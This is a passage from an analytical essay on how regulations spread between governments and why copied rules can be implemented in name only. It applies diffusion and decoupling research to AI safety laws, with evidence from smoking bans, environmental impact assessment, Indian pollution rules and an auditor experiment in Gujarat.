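All four mechanisms remained statistically significant in the joint model, but the coefficient for imitation shrank the most, falling by more than half, mainly because the model now included the learning measure. Shipan and Volden conclude that much of what had looked like imitation was learning, including learning from the bigger city itself. A researcher who had tested only imitation would have greatly overestimated its effect.

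They then checked whether the mechanisms differed in timing. A city that only wants to look like its larger neighbour should act quickly or move on to something else, whereas evidence about a policy stays useful for years and a competitor's law keeps its economic effect while it is in force. When they replaced each measure with its value two years earlier, the imitation coefficient fell by nearly half and was barely significant, while those for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter.

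Some effects also depended on city size. Each extra percentage point of the state's population covered raised the odds of adoption by 3.2% in a city of 50,000 and by 4.7% in a city of 500,000. A bigger neighbour's adoption raised the odds by 59% in a city of 50,000 and by 34% in a city of 500,000, and had no effect once a city reached about 1.2 million people. Competition mattered only in small cities, and between two neighbours of equal size its effect disappeared once each had about 147,000 people. States constrained large and small cities alike.

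Shipan and Volden attribute the difference in learning to large cities having bigger, more professional governments. This complicates the argument about AI rules, because governments with few staff may be both more likely to emulate and less able to enforce what they adopt. If so, emulation and poor enforcement will occur together even if neither causes the other.

### Why the measures are disputed

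Starke (2013), in *Qualitative Methods for the Study of Policy Diffusion*, describes a "twin challenge" for researchers, who must show that governments influenced one another and then identify the mechanism. Shipan and Volden's study is open to criticism on both counts.

*A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) compares two versions of a mathematical model in which governments choose among policies, knowing each policy's ideological position but not its practical benefits. Governments learn from one another's experience in one version and only from their own in the other. The two versions produce such similar patterns of adoption that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments that paid no attention to one another.

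Suppose twenty countries begin with voluntary guidelines for AI hiring software, and each passes a law after finding within a few years that companies ignore them. Countries with similar economies act at about the same time because they had similar problems. To a statistician, they would appear to be following their peers, even though none had looked abroad.

Adam (2016), in *Simulating policy diffusion through learning*, reached the same conclusion with a computer simulation. It placed 49 imaginary states on a seven-by-seven grid, about as many as in studies of the continental United States, and gave them all the less effective of two policies. At each of ten steps, every state could keep its policy or switch. In one scenario a state judged the policies only by its own experience, and in the other it relied mainly on its neighbours' experience. Clusters of similar policies were a poor guide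 to which scenario had produced them.

Adam found that reversals were a better guide. States that watched their neighbours were more likely to change policy and later change back, even with no change in their politics. Something similar happened in real life when the conservative coalition governing Bavaria introduced university tuition fees and later abolished them. But a reversal can also have purely domestic causes, and this test requires a rule to have been in force for some time, so it will be more useful for AI laws in a decade than it is now.

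The second part of Starke's challenge is harder. Gilardi (2010) observed that the evidence was usually too ambiguous to distinguish convincingly between learning, competition and emulation, and the antismoking study shows why. Suppose a large city bans smoking in restaurants and a smaller one nearby soon does the same. All three mechanisms predict the second ban, since the smaller city may have seen that restaurants stayed full, stopped fearing that a ban would send diners to the larger city, or wanted to seem equally modern.

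Maggetti and Gilardi argue that a valid measure of learning has to include information on whether the policy succeeded elsewhere. Shipan and Volden's measure does not, because they had no such information for cities. They defend their measure on the grounds that antismoking laws worked and cities rarely repealed them, so a city that looked at earlier adopters would have seen a success. They acknowledge that it would be less suitable for a policy without a clear record. AI safety rules lack such a record, so a study that used the same measure for them could not tell learning from adopting a rule because many others had.

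Labelling the same measure differently can reverse the conclusion. Many sociologists treat the number of earlier adopters as a sign of growing pressure to conform, which is emulation. Shipan and Volden use a version of that number, weighted by population, to measure learning. If it captures conformity instead, their joint model shows only that cities conformed more to the whole state than to one big neighbour. Their finding about timing counts somewhat against this reading, but not decisively. They predicted that emulation would fade quickly, which it should if it is the desire to keep up with a leader, but conformity to a norm should last and may grow as the norm spreads.

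Their coercion measure captures states stopping cities from passing laws, whereas most discussions of coercion concern a stronger party making a weaker one adopt something. A city may also skip a smoking law because its state already has one, which is hardly coercion. The pre-emption result is convincing within its scope, but it offers little evidence about how pressure spreads a rule.

The difficulty of telling mechanisms apart affects the whole field of policy diffusion research. Maggetti and Gilardi examined 114 articles published between 1990 and 2012 and recorded how each measured the mechanisms it discussed. Researchers measured learning by the policy's success 18 times, by geographical closeness 10 times and by shared membership of an organisation 7 times. They used similarity of position within a network to measure learning 6 times, emulation 12 times and competition 13 times. Two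 researchers with the same data could therefore report different mechanisms.

Emulation, the subject of the first premise of the argument about AI rules, is the mechanism that researchers have had the most trouble measuring. Maggetti and Gilardi compared articles published up to 2008 with later ones and found that the number of distinct ways of measuring learning had fallen from seven to four and of competition from five to two, while the number for emulation had risen from five to six. Three times, researchers had measured emulation using a measure of success, which ought to indicate learning.

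Blatter and colleagues trace the difficulty of telling the four standard mechanisms apart to the mechanisms themselves, which emerged piecemeal from empirical work. They describe emulation as a "residual category" for everything to do with perceptions and standards of appropriateness. A researcher who finds no sign of learning, competition or coercion may therefore attribute whatever is left to emulation, including cases that nobody has explained.

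Their alternative has four types, based on two distinctions. One is whether governments act on calculation or on shared beliefs. The other is whether the relationship is symmetric, as between sovereign states or rival ideologies, or asymmetric, as when governments follow a higher court or a dominant body of expertise.

| | Symmetric | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Interest-driven: a government responds to information from abroad, or to the effects of foreign policies, in its own interest | Rights-driven: a government responds to legal duties or conditions of membership |
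| Shared beliefs | Ideology-driven: parties or campaigners with common values carry a policy across borders | Recognition-driven: a policy becomes the accepted solution through expert endorsement or sudden public attention |

The typology helps separate kinds of influence that "emulation" lumps together, such as that of an international party family and that of an expert body. It helps less in judging whether adopters have learned that a rule works. It classes a government that adopts what experts call best practice as recognition-driven, whether the government trusts the experts' judgement or only wants to look responsible, although the first motive counts as learning and the second as emulation. It also puts both information and economic competition under interest-driven diffusion. Blatter and colleagues designed the scheme for liberal democracies, but other countries regulate AI too. The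 older four mechanisms therefore suit the argument better, provided that each has its own evidence.

### Five tests for a single rule

Statistical studies need many adopters and many years of data, and AI rules have few of either. Researchers can still investigate why a particular government or company adopted a particular rule. Five questions help, though none is enough alone.

The easiest question to answer is whether results existed when the adopter acted, since this requires only dates. If the original rule had not yet taken effect, the adopter could not have learned from its outcomes, but it could have learned from its design or responded to trade or outside pressure. Even if results existed, the adopter may not have looked at them, so this test can rule out outcome learning but cannot establish any mechanism.

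Checking whether governments copy successful rules or prestigious countries helps separate learning from emulation only when the two differ, for example when a little-known country has a rule with a good record and a famous one has a rule with a poor record or none. Copying the famous country's rule then suggests emulation. But success can mean votes as well as results, and policymakers filter others' experience through their own ideology, as Gilardi and Wasserfallen note, so a government may pass over the most effective rule and still be learning. The EU is a harder case because it has both prestige and a very large market. A country that copies the AI Act may admire the EU or want to sell there, and knowing how much of its AI industry exports to Europe helps distinguish these motives.

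Long identical passages in two laws are strong evidence of influence, although both drafters may have copied a third text. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that California required some bots to disclose themselves in 2018, before the EU proposed its own rule, so a similar duty elsewhere need not come from Brussels. Shared wording is also very weak evidence of motive. For instance, we can tell from the wording of New York's law that it drew on California's law on frontier models, but not why. An emulator may copy word for word, but so may a learner who thinks the original is well drafted, a government that wants its companies to face identical duties, or one whose trading partner demanded equivalence. Influence is also possible when two laws share little text, because a drafter can borrow an idea and reword it completely.

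One test is whether the adopter adapted the rule to local institutions. This test is more useful for the second premise, on whether adopters understand what they copy, than for the first. Replacing "European Commission" with the name of a ministry requires no understanding of how the rule works, but some changes do. For example, a country that copies the AI Act but has no counterpart to the EU's standards bodies or independent assessors has to find substitutes or drop the duties that depend on them. If it does so sensibly, its officials have learned from the design. That does not prove that they adopted the rule because of learning, since an emulator can also employ careful drafters. Failure to adapt is equally ambiguous, because it may come from haste or a shortage of lawyers.

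Checking the legislative record is the only one of the five tests that directly examines the reasons given for a law. Impact assessments, committee hearings and ministers' speeches may cite foreign results, the example of leading countries, access to a market or the terms of an agreement. But politicians choose their stated reasons for effect. Few would tell a parliament that they want a law because admired countries have one, and many would cite evidence that they found after making up their minds. Legislators may also vote for the same law for different reasons. Documents that officials did not write for the public, such as drafting notes released later, deserve more weight, as do admissions that embarrass the speaker.

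A study of newspaper coverage of smoking bans gives some reason to take public debate seriously. In *Policy Diffusion: The Issue-Definition Stage*, Gilardi, Shipan and Wueest (2018) used software to sort more than 52,000 newspaper paragraphs by topic. The paragraphs came from 49 states and were published between 1996 and 2013. When states that a given state tended to follow had adopted bans, its newspapers changed how much they wrote about practical matters, such as the effect on bars, restaurants and casinos, as one would expect if people were learning from experience elsewhere. The amount they wrote about freedom and health showed no such link.

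The researchers expected those moral arguments to become less frequent as bans spread, on the theory that people stop arguing for a norm once they take it for granted. They did not find this decline. Still, if conformity is strongest when nobody feels a need to mention it, a legislative debate that contains no appeals to what respectable countries do is weak evidence against emulation.

The tests are most informative in combination. Suppose a country sells almost no software to Europe and has no agreement with the EU on AI rules. It copies the high-risk duties before they apply anywhere, keeps references to standards bodies it does not have, and passes the law after speeches about joining the world's leading digital nations. Outcome learning is impossible, design learning looks unlikely, and there is no obvious economic or outside pressure, so emulation is the best explanation. If half of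 the country's software exports went to Europe, the same text and speeches would fit competition almost as well.

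## What makes implementation hollow

The argument's third premise is that adopters who do not understand a rule implement it hollowly. Testing this premise requires a definition of "hollow" that does not depend on why anyone adopted the rule. If a law counted as hollow whenever a government passed it for show, emulation would lead to hollow laws by definition.

### Decoupling

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) distinguished an organisation's formal structure (departments, job titles, programmes and written procedures) from the work its people do each day. When an organisation adopts a structure for legitimacy, they argued, general rules fit particular cases badly, and rules from different sources contradict one another. Since close inspection would expose these problems, organisations inspect less and leave staff to work out what to do. Meyer and Rowan called the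 resulting gap between formal structure and daily work decoupling.

Decoupled organisations also tend to avoid evidence that would reveal the gap between their formal rules and their practice. In Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals try to ignore cure rates and schools play down measures of achievement. If AI regulators do the same, the hollowest rules will have the least published data, and researchers who study only well-documented rules will underestimate the problem.

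Decoupling can occur without fraud. Staff who know that an official procedure is unworkable often cooperate informally to get the job done. An AI inspector who gives up on a badly copied form and phones the developer to ask about known faults departs from the rule, but may serve its purpose better than one who fills in the form.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished two forms of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, people do not follow the formal policy, while in means–ends decoupling they follow it but it achieves little. Reviewing earlier research, Bromley and Powell argue that means–ends decoupling is now more common, because growing demands for accountability make it harder to adopt a policy without carrying it out, and that it does more damage. Organisations that cannot tell whether their activities work build increasingly complex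 structures to monitor them, reform themselves repeatedly and often divert resources from their core goals.

The ends that matter here are the rule's own, as stated in its text or by its sponsors. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, would count a recycling scheme as decoupled if it ran well but contributed little to the organisation's main goal. That test does not suit safety rules, because an assessment that delays a product may hurt the developer's profits while doing exactly what the law is for.

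A policy's stated purpose may not be its real one. *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) questions the usual assumption that it is. A law passed only to calm voters might do what lawmakers wanted and protect nobody. It would still count as decoupled, because researchers can check a stated purpose more easily than a private one.

A rule is hollow if it is in force on paper but has a marked and lasting gap of either kind. Nobody has set a standard threshold for "marked", so a study has to choose one and state it.

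### An example with 100 systems

Suppose a law requires a risk assessment for every high-risk AI system, and a country has 100 such systems. Developers file 80 assessments and change 10 systems as a result.

| Figure | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 systems have a filing | A policy–practice gap of 20% on the duty to file | Whether the assessments are any good |
| 10 of 80 filings (12.5%) changed the system | Some assessments affect design, which bears on the means–ends gap | Whether the changes reduced risk, and whether the other 70 systems needed any |
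| Harm, compared with what it would have been without the law | The means–ends gap itself | How far to trust the estimate of harm without the law |

The 20% figure may be too low. If the law requires a competent assessment and 30 of the 80 filings are templates with the product's name filled in, only 50 systems comply. The total of 100 may also be too low. If developers have misclassified another 60 systems as low-risk, the total is 160, and half of them have no filing.

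The number of changes made after assessments doesn't by itself show whether the assessments work. If only ten of 80 assessments lead to changes, the other 70 systems may have been safe already, or their developers may have fixed the faults beforehand because they knew an assessment was coming. Even 60 changes would prove little if most were cosmetic.

Suppose the 100 systems would harm 2,000 people a year without the law. If the 10 changed systems are the most dangerous and would harm 1,100 of those people, halving that number cuts the total by 27.5%. If the 10 are average, they would harm 200, and halving that cuts the total by 5%. If developers merely reworded a notice that nobody reads, the total does not fall. The filing figures are identical in all three cases. Harm could even rise if writing assessments took engineers away from fixing faults.

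*Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) describes a similar case in Indian schools. A 1996 survey found 48% of teachers absent in the rural areas of several states. In 2001 the national government launched a programme of bigger budgets, better buildings, more teachers and more training. Enrolment rose, and many people regarded the programme as a success. But when the surveyors returned in 2008, their preliminary figure for absence was again 48%, and separate research across the country found no systematic improvement in children's reading and mathematics. Counting classrooms and pupils would not have revealed that teachers were not doing what their jobs required, or that the extra resources were not producing more learning.

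Better monitoring can make organisations carry out a policy without making the policy achieve its goal. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022) describes organisations that adopt a policy symbolically, put real effort into it once they come under closer scrutiny, and still miss its goal. An AI regulator might similarly obtain all 20 missing filings without making anyone safer.

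### Mimicry, failed transfer and symbolic compliance

Three other ideas overlap with decoupling. They concern different actors, and each includes a claim about causes that the definition of "hollow" leaves out.

Implementation can be hollow because the agency that is supposed to apply a rule does not function. Pritchett and his co-authors use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for organisations that hide this by copying the outward form of successful ones elsewhere. In Solomon Islands, a large foreign aid mission produced a modern courthouse and jail that cost millions of dollars. The courthouse was used only twice in its first year. The jail had a handful of inmates, magistrates seldom visited, and the backlog of 800 cases kept growing. An AI regulator could likewise have a website, a director and a seat at international meetings without ever having examined a system.

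Mimicry can be a deliberate attempt to hide failure, but it can also be an honest mistake. The book chapter *Looking like a state*, by Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, describes governments that replicate others' best practice and confuse form with function, so that "looks like" takes the place of "does". In both cases, mimicry involves copying others' forms. That makes it a poor definition of hollowness here, because the argument uses copying to explain hollowness, and this definition would already include copying.

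In *Learning from Abroad* (2000), the political scientists David Dolowitz and David Marsh give three reasons why a policy that worked in one country may fail in another. The borrower may know too little about how the policy operates in the original country (uninformed transfer), leave out elements that made it succeed (incomplete transfer), or pay too little attention to differences between the two countries (inappropriate transfer).

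Copying would be uninformed if a country adopted the EU AI Act's duty of accuracy without realising that the details depend on technical standards. It would be incomplete if the country adopted the duties on providers but not the independent bodies that check some of them. Even if officials understood the duties well, copying them might be inappropriate if nearly all of the country's AI systems came from foreign companies beyond its regulator's reach, because the duties fall mainly on providers.

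Of the three types, uninformed transfer is closest to the argument's second premise, that emulators lack the understanding to apply a rule. Incomplete transfer can be deliberate, since a government may know what the independent bodies do and decide that it cannot afford them. All three can cause hollow implementation, but finding one does not show that the rule is hollow in practice.

Symbolic compliance concerns the companies that a law regulates. Lauren Edelman, an American scholar of law and organisations, developed the idea by studying the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but did not clearly define it. Companies responded with anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures, and virtually all now have such policies. Yet Edelman notes in *Working law* that women and minorities remain underrepresented, especially in senior jobs, and tend to earn less.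 That does not prove the policies useless, because the gaps might have been wider without them.

Courts then began to treat the policies as signs of compliance. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, a statistical analysis of federal judicial opinions from the first 35 years after the act, found that employers did much better when judges uncritically accepted the existence of such policies as evidence about whether discrimination had occurred. Employers with good policies may also discriminate less, which would explain part of the result, but judges cannot tell whether a policy is good without examining it.

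If courts accept a document as compliance, the policy–practice gap disappears from the record because the standard now matches the practice, but any means–ends gap remains. In a review on the publisher's page for Edelman's book (2016), the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec identifies three factors that favour this outcome: ambiguous law, no clear measures of results, and intermediaries who interpret the law for companies. She finds all three in financial regulation as well. AI safety rules certainly have the first two, and corporate privacy programmes provide a longer record of the same pressures.

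### Unwillingness and incapacity

Bromley and colleagues note that policy–practice decoupling can come from a lack of will or a lack of capacity. In the example of 100 systems, suppose that 12 of the 20 developers who did not file had never heard of the duty, and the other 8 had decided that a fine would cost less than filing. Clear guidance would help the 12, but the 8 would file only if the fine were bigger or they were more likely to be caught.

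The wrong remedy can make hollow implementation worse. An agency that does not want to enforce a law may spend extra money on offices and conferences. An agency that wants to enforce the law but lacks engineers may respond to threats by approving filings it does not understand, which raises the compliance figures and hides the problem.

*Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies and found both kinds of cause. Companies under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When they responded without firm-wide coordination, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes unplanned, so a gap alone is poor evidence of bad faith.

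Officials can also lack capacity because the rule they copied is too complex for them. Mozambique adopted new public-finance laws and a state-of-the-art information system. Pritchett and his co-authors report that it scored better than every African country except South Africa and Mauritius on an assessment designed by aid donors. But it averaged a B on the measures of formal change and a C on those of implementation. Ministry officials said that the new system required management skills they did not have, and that nobody had asked them what they needed. Pritchett and his colleagues call this premature load bearing, which means giving a new organisation overly complex tasks too early.

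Capacity can take a very long time to build. Pritchett and colleagues calculated that the 15 countries with the weakest administrations would need 672 years on average to reach Singapore's level at their pace since independence. This is a straight-line projection from rough ratings, so the exact number means little. An AI regulator is also much smaller than a whole civil service, and a country might staff one with a few dozen specialists.

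Unwillingness and incapacity are hard to separate when a government could fund a regulator but chooses not to, since the unwillingness then causes the incapacity. Training the regulator's staff will not help much if the next budget cuts their jobs. If enforcement improves when resources arrive, a shortage was probably the main obstacle.

A rule's design can also make implementation hollow. *Where Is the Accountability in International Accountability Standards?* (2011) argues that some voluntary standards are easier than others to adopt in form only, and that adopting one can give a company a "credibility cover" against closer scrutiny. A frontier safety framework that lets the developer set its own thresholds and judge its own tests would be easy to use this way, whether or not any developer does so.

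This narrows the third premise of the argument about AI rules. Understanding is only one part of capacity, which also includes money, staff, information and legal powers. A hollow law supports the premise only if better understanding would have made it less hollow, so a law that a government understands but refuses to enforce does not support it.

### Three hard cases

A law may come into force before its regulator exists. If the law's duties start later, there is no gap between law and practice yet, because nobody is failing to do what the law requires. If the duties already apply, a year spent hiring staff is still an ordinary delay, but five years without a budget or a director is a lasting gap. Even a regulator with a budget and a director may exist only in form, as the Solomon Islands courthouse shows, so a better test is whether it has handled any cases.

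The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties exposes a weakness in the definition. The postponed duties do not count as hollow because they are not in force, so legislators avoided a gap between rule and practice by changing the rule instead of the practice. A government that postponed its duties every two years would never have a hollow law by this definition, but the public would be no better protected than under a hollow law. Studies of implementation should therefore record postponements separately.

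Everyone might comply with another law without it reducing any harm. Such a law counts as hollow because of the means–ends gap, though this stretches the ordinary meaning of the word, since everyone has done what the law required. In some ways, it would be clearer to call it a bad rule that was implemented well. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, raise a related doubt about whether the means–ends idea still belongs to the original theory.

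The cause of a failure matters more than its label. If a copied law also fails in the country that wrote it, the copier's lack of understanding did not cause the failure. A rule that works at home but fails abroad despite similar compliance would support the third premise, but the EU's high-risk duties do not yet allow that comparison. We may not know for many years whether a law against rare disasters works.

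A dormant law can also be revived. Suppose a country passes an AI law in 2026 and ignores it until 2031, when a court orders the government to apply it or a new government funds a regulator. The law was hollow only for those five years, so any finding that a law is hollow needs a date. If a dormant law has a 5% chance of revival each year, about 14% of such laws will be revived within three years and 40% within ten. A study done after three years could be accurate for that period but would be a poor guide to how many of the laws are eventually used.

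Reviving a dormant law does not always close the gap between the law and what companies do. A new government might enforce the law only against companies that had criticised the government. The regulator would then bring real cases and impose fines, but most developers would go on ignoring the law, and the people it was meant to protect would be no safer.

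## Evidence from environmental law

Countries have copied one another's environmental laws for more than fifty years, long enough for researchers to see what the copied rules did. The evidence bears mainly on the argument's third premise, that adopters who do not understand a rule implement it in name only. Its recurring weakness is that the researchers who measured pollution usually did not study why countries had adopted the rules.

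### Impact assessment

Environmental impact assessment is probably the most widely copied environmental rule. The United States introduced it in the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. Before a federal agency takes a major action that could significantly affect the environment, such as building a dam, it must publish a statement of the likely effects and the alternatives. The duty is procedural, so an agency that fulfills it may go ahead even if the statement predicts serious damage.

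Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand and Sweden were early followers of the United States in adopting environmental impact assessment. According to *Environmental Impact Assessment*, a book chapter on the procedure's record, more than 100 countries besides the United States eventually adopted it, as did international lenders and many businesses. The lenders' role makes it harder to claim that the procedure spread by emulation, because a government that wanted a loan for a dam had a reason to assess the dam's effects, whatever it thought of the procedure.

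Environmental impact assessment also inspired other kinds of impact assessment, and those in AI laws resemble it closely. A public body that assesses an AI system's effect on fundamental rights under the EU AI Act is judging its own plan, as an American agency does when it assesses a dam it wants to build.

In 2002 the sociologists Ann Hironaka and Evan Schofer examined impact assessment as a case of decoupling, a lasting gap between a formal rule and practice. In their account, countries adopted the procedure as part of a worldwide model of what a responsible state does, and many then carried it out poorly. The argument about AI rules predicts this pattern, but it does not show that emulation caused the poor results. A country that follows worldwide models may also lack trained staff, which could explain the poor results instead.

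Weak influence on decisions is not necessarily a sign of bad copying either. In *The interminable issue of effectiveness*, Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues (2004) analysed studies of what impact assessments had achieved and concluded that the assessments played a limited role in whether projects went ahead and how they were designed. They attributed this mainly to "passive integration", meaning that the assessment did not actively shape the decision it was supposed to inform. If that is a flaw in the procedure, even a government that understood the procedure perfectly would import the flaw. According to the book chapter, the procedure at its best has got some proposals changed or cancelled, brought less damaging alternatives into consideration, and given independent experts and the public more chance to comment. Cashmore and colleagues' conclusion is only about outcomes, not about why countries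 adopted the procedure.

### Many laws and weak enforcement

The gap between law and practice extends beyond impact assessment. In 2019, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published the first worldwide report on whether countries apply their environmental laws. According to Devex's *UN reports failure to enforce environmental laws*, the number of these laws had grown 38-fold since 1972, but enforcement had fallen far behind. Agencies lacked money, data and means of enforcement, and they coordinated poorly. Governments also lacked the political will to apply laws that might affect people's livelihoods, land, property or profits. The latest edition (UNEP, 2023), based on a survey covering 193 countries, again examines institutions, public participation and access to justice as well as the laws themselves.

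The 38-fold increase is in the number of laws, which was small in 1972, so it is little help in estimating how many of today's laws have no real effect. The list of causes is more useful because only some of them could be a lack of understanding. A government that fears for its landowners' profits may understand the law very well. UNEP's findings concern what happened after adoption, and they do not separate laws that governments passed after studying the evidence from laws they passed for appearance.

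Schofer and Hironaka returned to the subject in 2005 and asked when global rules do change outcomes. They proposed three conditions: the rules are highly structured, they reach actors at several levels (such as governments, agencies, companies and citizens), and they persist over time. They tested this by relating the growth of international environmental institutions to countries' emissions of carbon dioxide and ozone-damaging chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Emissions were lower where and when the institutions were stronger.

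None of the three conditions concerns motive, so if Schofer and Hironaka are right, a rule that spreads by emulation can still work, provided enough people and organisations keep pressing for it. Comparing the two gases is a rather uneven test, though. The treaty on CFCs set binding deadlines, restricted trade with countries that stayed out and paid poorer members to comply, and industry had substitutes to sell. Nearly everything an industrial economy does emits carbon dioxide, and many things besides international institutions affect how much a country emits.

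A later study, *Outcomes of global environmentalism* (2012), reported that countries with closer ties to "world culture", much the same idea as Meyer's world society, used less chemical fertiliser and pesticide, although the effect varied with a country's position in the world economy. Such ties are the closest this research comes to measuring emulation. But they are weak evidence of why a country adopted any particular law, because the international bodies that spread norms also spread evidence and sometimes money.

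Hironaka's *Greening the Globe* explains how weak institutions might have such effects. It compares the process to a bee swarm, in which many small influences add up. International bodies can rarely force anyone to act, but they can set agendas, spread new norms and help people who already want change. On this view, a law that a government passed for show can become useful once campaigners can sue the government over it. Something like this happened in India, at least for air pollution.

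### Air and water in India

Greenstone and Hanna (2014), in *Environmental Regulations, Air and Water Pollution, and Infant Mortality in India*, compared three programmes that resembled American and European rules:

- **Catalytic converters.** From 1995, new petrol cars in Delhi, Mumbai, Kolkata and Chennai had to have these devices, which clean exhaust gases. The rule reached 45 more cities in 1998.
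- **Action plans.** Starting with Delhi in 1996, India's supreme court ordered 17 badly polluted cities to draw up plans, which could include cleaner fuel, new bypasses and limits on industry.
- **The National River Conservation Plan.** This began on the Ganges in 1985 and grew to cover 164 cities on 35 rivers. Its main instrument was the sewage treatment plant.

Greenstone and Hanna assembled pollution readings from 1986 to 2007, covering air in about 140 cities and rivers in 424. Cities joined the programmes in different years, so the researchers could compare changes in cities that had joined with changes over the same period in cities that had not. They also took into account that pollution in the joining cities was often already following a different trend.

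That adjustment makes a large difference to the result for converters. Before the rule, airborne particles in the cities that adopted it were rising by 7.8 micrograms per cubic metre a year relative to other cities. Afterwards the yearly change was 10.8 micrograms lower, which turned the rise into a fall of 3 micrograms a year. There was also a one-off increase of 5.6 micrograms, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimated effect after five years is therefore 5.6 − (5 × 10.8), or about −48 micrograms. About 39 of those 48 micrograms are the rise that would have occurred had the old trend continued, and only about 9 are an actual fall relative to other cities.

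| Programme | Pollution measure | Estimated effect after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Catalytic converters | Particles | 19% lower |
| Catalytic converters | Sulphur dioxide | 69% lower |
| Catalytic converters | Nitrogen dioxide | 17% lower, but not statistically significant |
| Action plans | Particles and sulphur dioxide | No detectable effect |
| Action plans | Nitrogen dioxide | Lower, at the edge of significance |
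| River plan | Faecal bacteria | No detectable effect |
| River plan | Two measures of oxygen in the water | No improvement, and some signs of worsening |

The percentages are shares of the average level across India in 1987–1990.

The improvement in sulphur dioxide looks too large to come from the rule alone, because most sulphur dioxide comes from power stations and the rule applied only to new petrol cars. Something else was probably happening in the same cities. A further test identified the year in which each pollutant's trend changed most. For particles, this was the second year after adoption, as expected if the rule worked, but for sulphur dioxide it was the year before adoption. Infant deaths fell slightly in cities with the converter rule, but by too little to distinguish from chance. The evidence that the air rules did more than the water rules is still fairly strong, because none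 of the three measures of river quality improved.

India passed its water act in 1974, seven years before its air act, and the same pollution boards were responsible for applying both. The difference was that the supreme court backed the air programmes. Indian citizens can bring public interest cases before the court, which Greenstone and Hanna describe as widely considered the country's most effective public institution. Campaigners brought such cases over air pollution, and the court ordered measures, set up a body to monitor them in Delhi and followed up. Officials could also enforce the converter rule by refusing to register new cars without a converter, although some owners reportedly had the device removed later.

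Nobody was clearly responsible for the rivers. National boards, state boards and local departments shared the work, and many of them had no power to enforce anything. The plan had no dedicated source of money, and the national government changed the states' share of the cost three times. By March 2009, 152 of the 165 towns then in the plan had approval to build sewage treatment capacity, but construction had begun in only 82. In 15 towns, nobody had spent any national or state money.

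Greenstone and Hanna cautiously attribute the contrast to public demand. They cite estimates that outdoor air pollution kills about ten times as many people worldwide as unsafe water and sanitation. Middle-class families, who are the most likely to campaign, can boil their water or buy it bottled but cannot avoid the air. The *Times of India* mentioned air pollution about three times as often as water pollution. The statistical evidence is weaker. When they divided the cities by literacy and by press coverage, five of six comparisons suggested that converters cut pollution more where demand was higher, but only one was statistically significant.

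Understanding doesn't obviously explain why India succeeded with a borrowed air rule and failed with a borrowed water rule, since the same pollution boards were involved in both. But the water rule was harder to carry out. A carmaker can fit a catalytic converter in the factory, while a town has to raise the money for a sewage plant, build it and keep it running. Greenstone and Hanna explain why the court took an interest in air pollution, but they did not investigate whether India first adopted these kinds of rules because of evidence or because other countries had them.

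### Who pays the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a single cause of hollow implementation. In 1996, after inspections had failed to control industrial pollution, the state's high court required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state pollution board. The scheme had safeguards on paper. For example, an auditor could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose certification for an inaccurate report.

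By the late 2000s, auditors, plants and the board agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, which was less than it cost to take and analyse the samples, and some auditors had evidently not taken them.

In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to change the system for a random half of 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors were paid according to how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and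 the least accurate quarter received 35,000. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers had engineers repeat readings at both groups of plants. The percentages below follow from their published estimates.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
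| Readings within the legal limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, false readings tended to fall just below the limit, where they would attract little notice. Auditors reported particle levels from boiler chimneys between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of plants, but the engineers found levels in that range at only 19%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from attracting better firms.

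About six months after the last audits, average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others, mostly because of cleaner waste water. This is a substantial difference because plants varied so widely. For one common measure of water pollution, it would be about 43 milligrams per litre, when the legal limit is 30. The average is influenced by a few extremely dirty plants, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the effect.

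Yet the share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the board punished violations. It threatened the plant with closure or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases when a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore risked little if an auditor reported their readings honestly.

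The board's willingness to punish was essential. It had used its legal powers to cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment, but it lacked accurate information. A regulator without such powers could have adopted the same reform and received truthful reports without any fall in pollution.

Duflo and colleagues did not measure why Gujarat adopted its audit scheme, and they did not need to. Both groups of plants were under the same law and the same regulator, so neither the motive for the law nor the regulator's understanding of it can explain the difference between them. The experiment shows that badly designed incentives alone can make a rule ineffective. Better understanding would not obviously have prevented this, because Gujarat's arrangement was normal: in every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hires the auditor. A state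 that faithfully copied the best-known audit systems would also have copied this conflict of interest.

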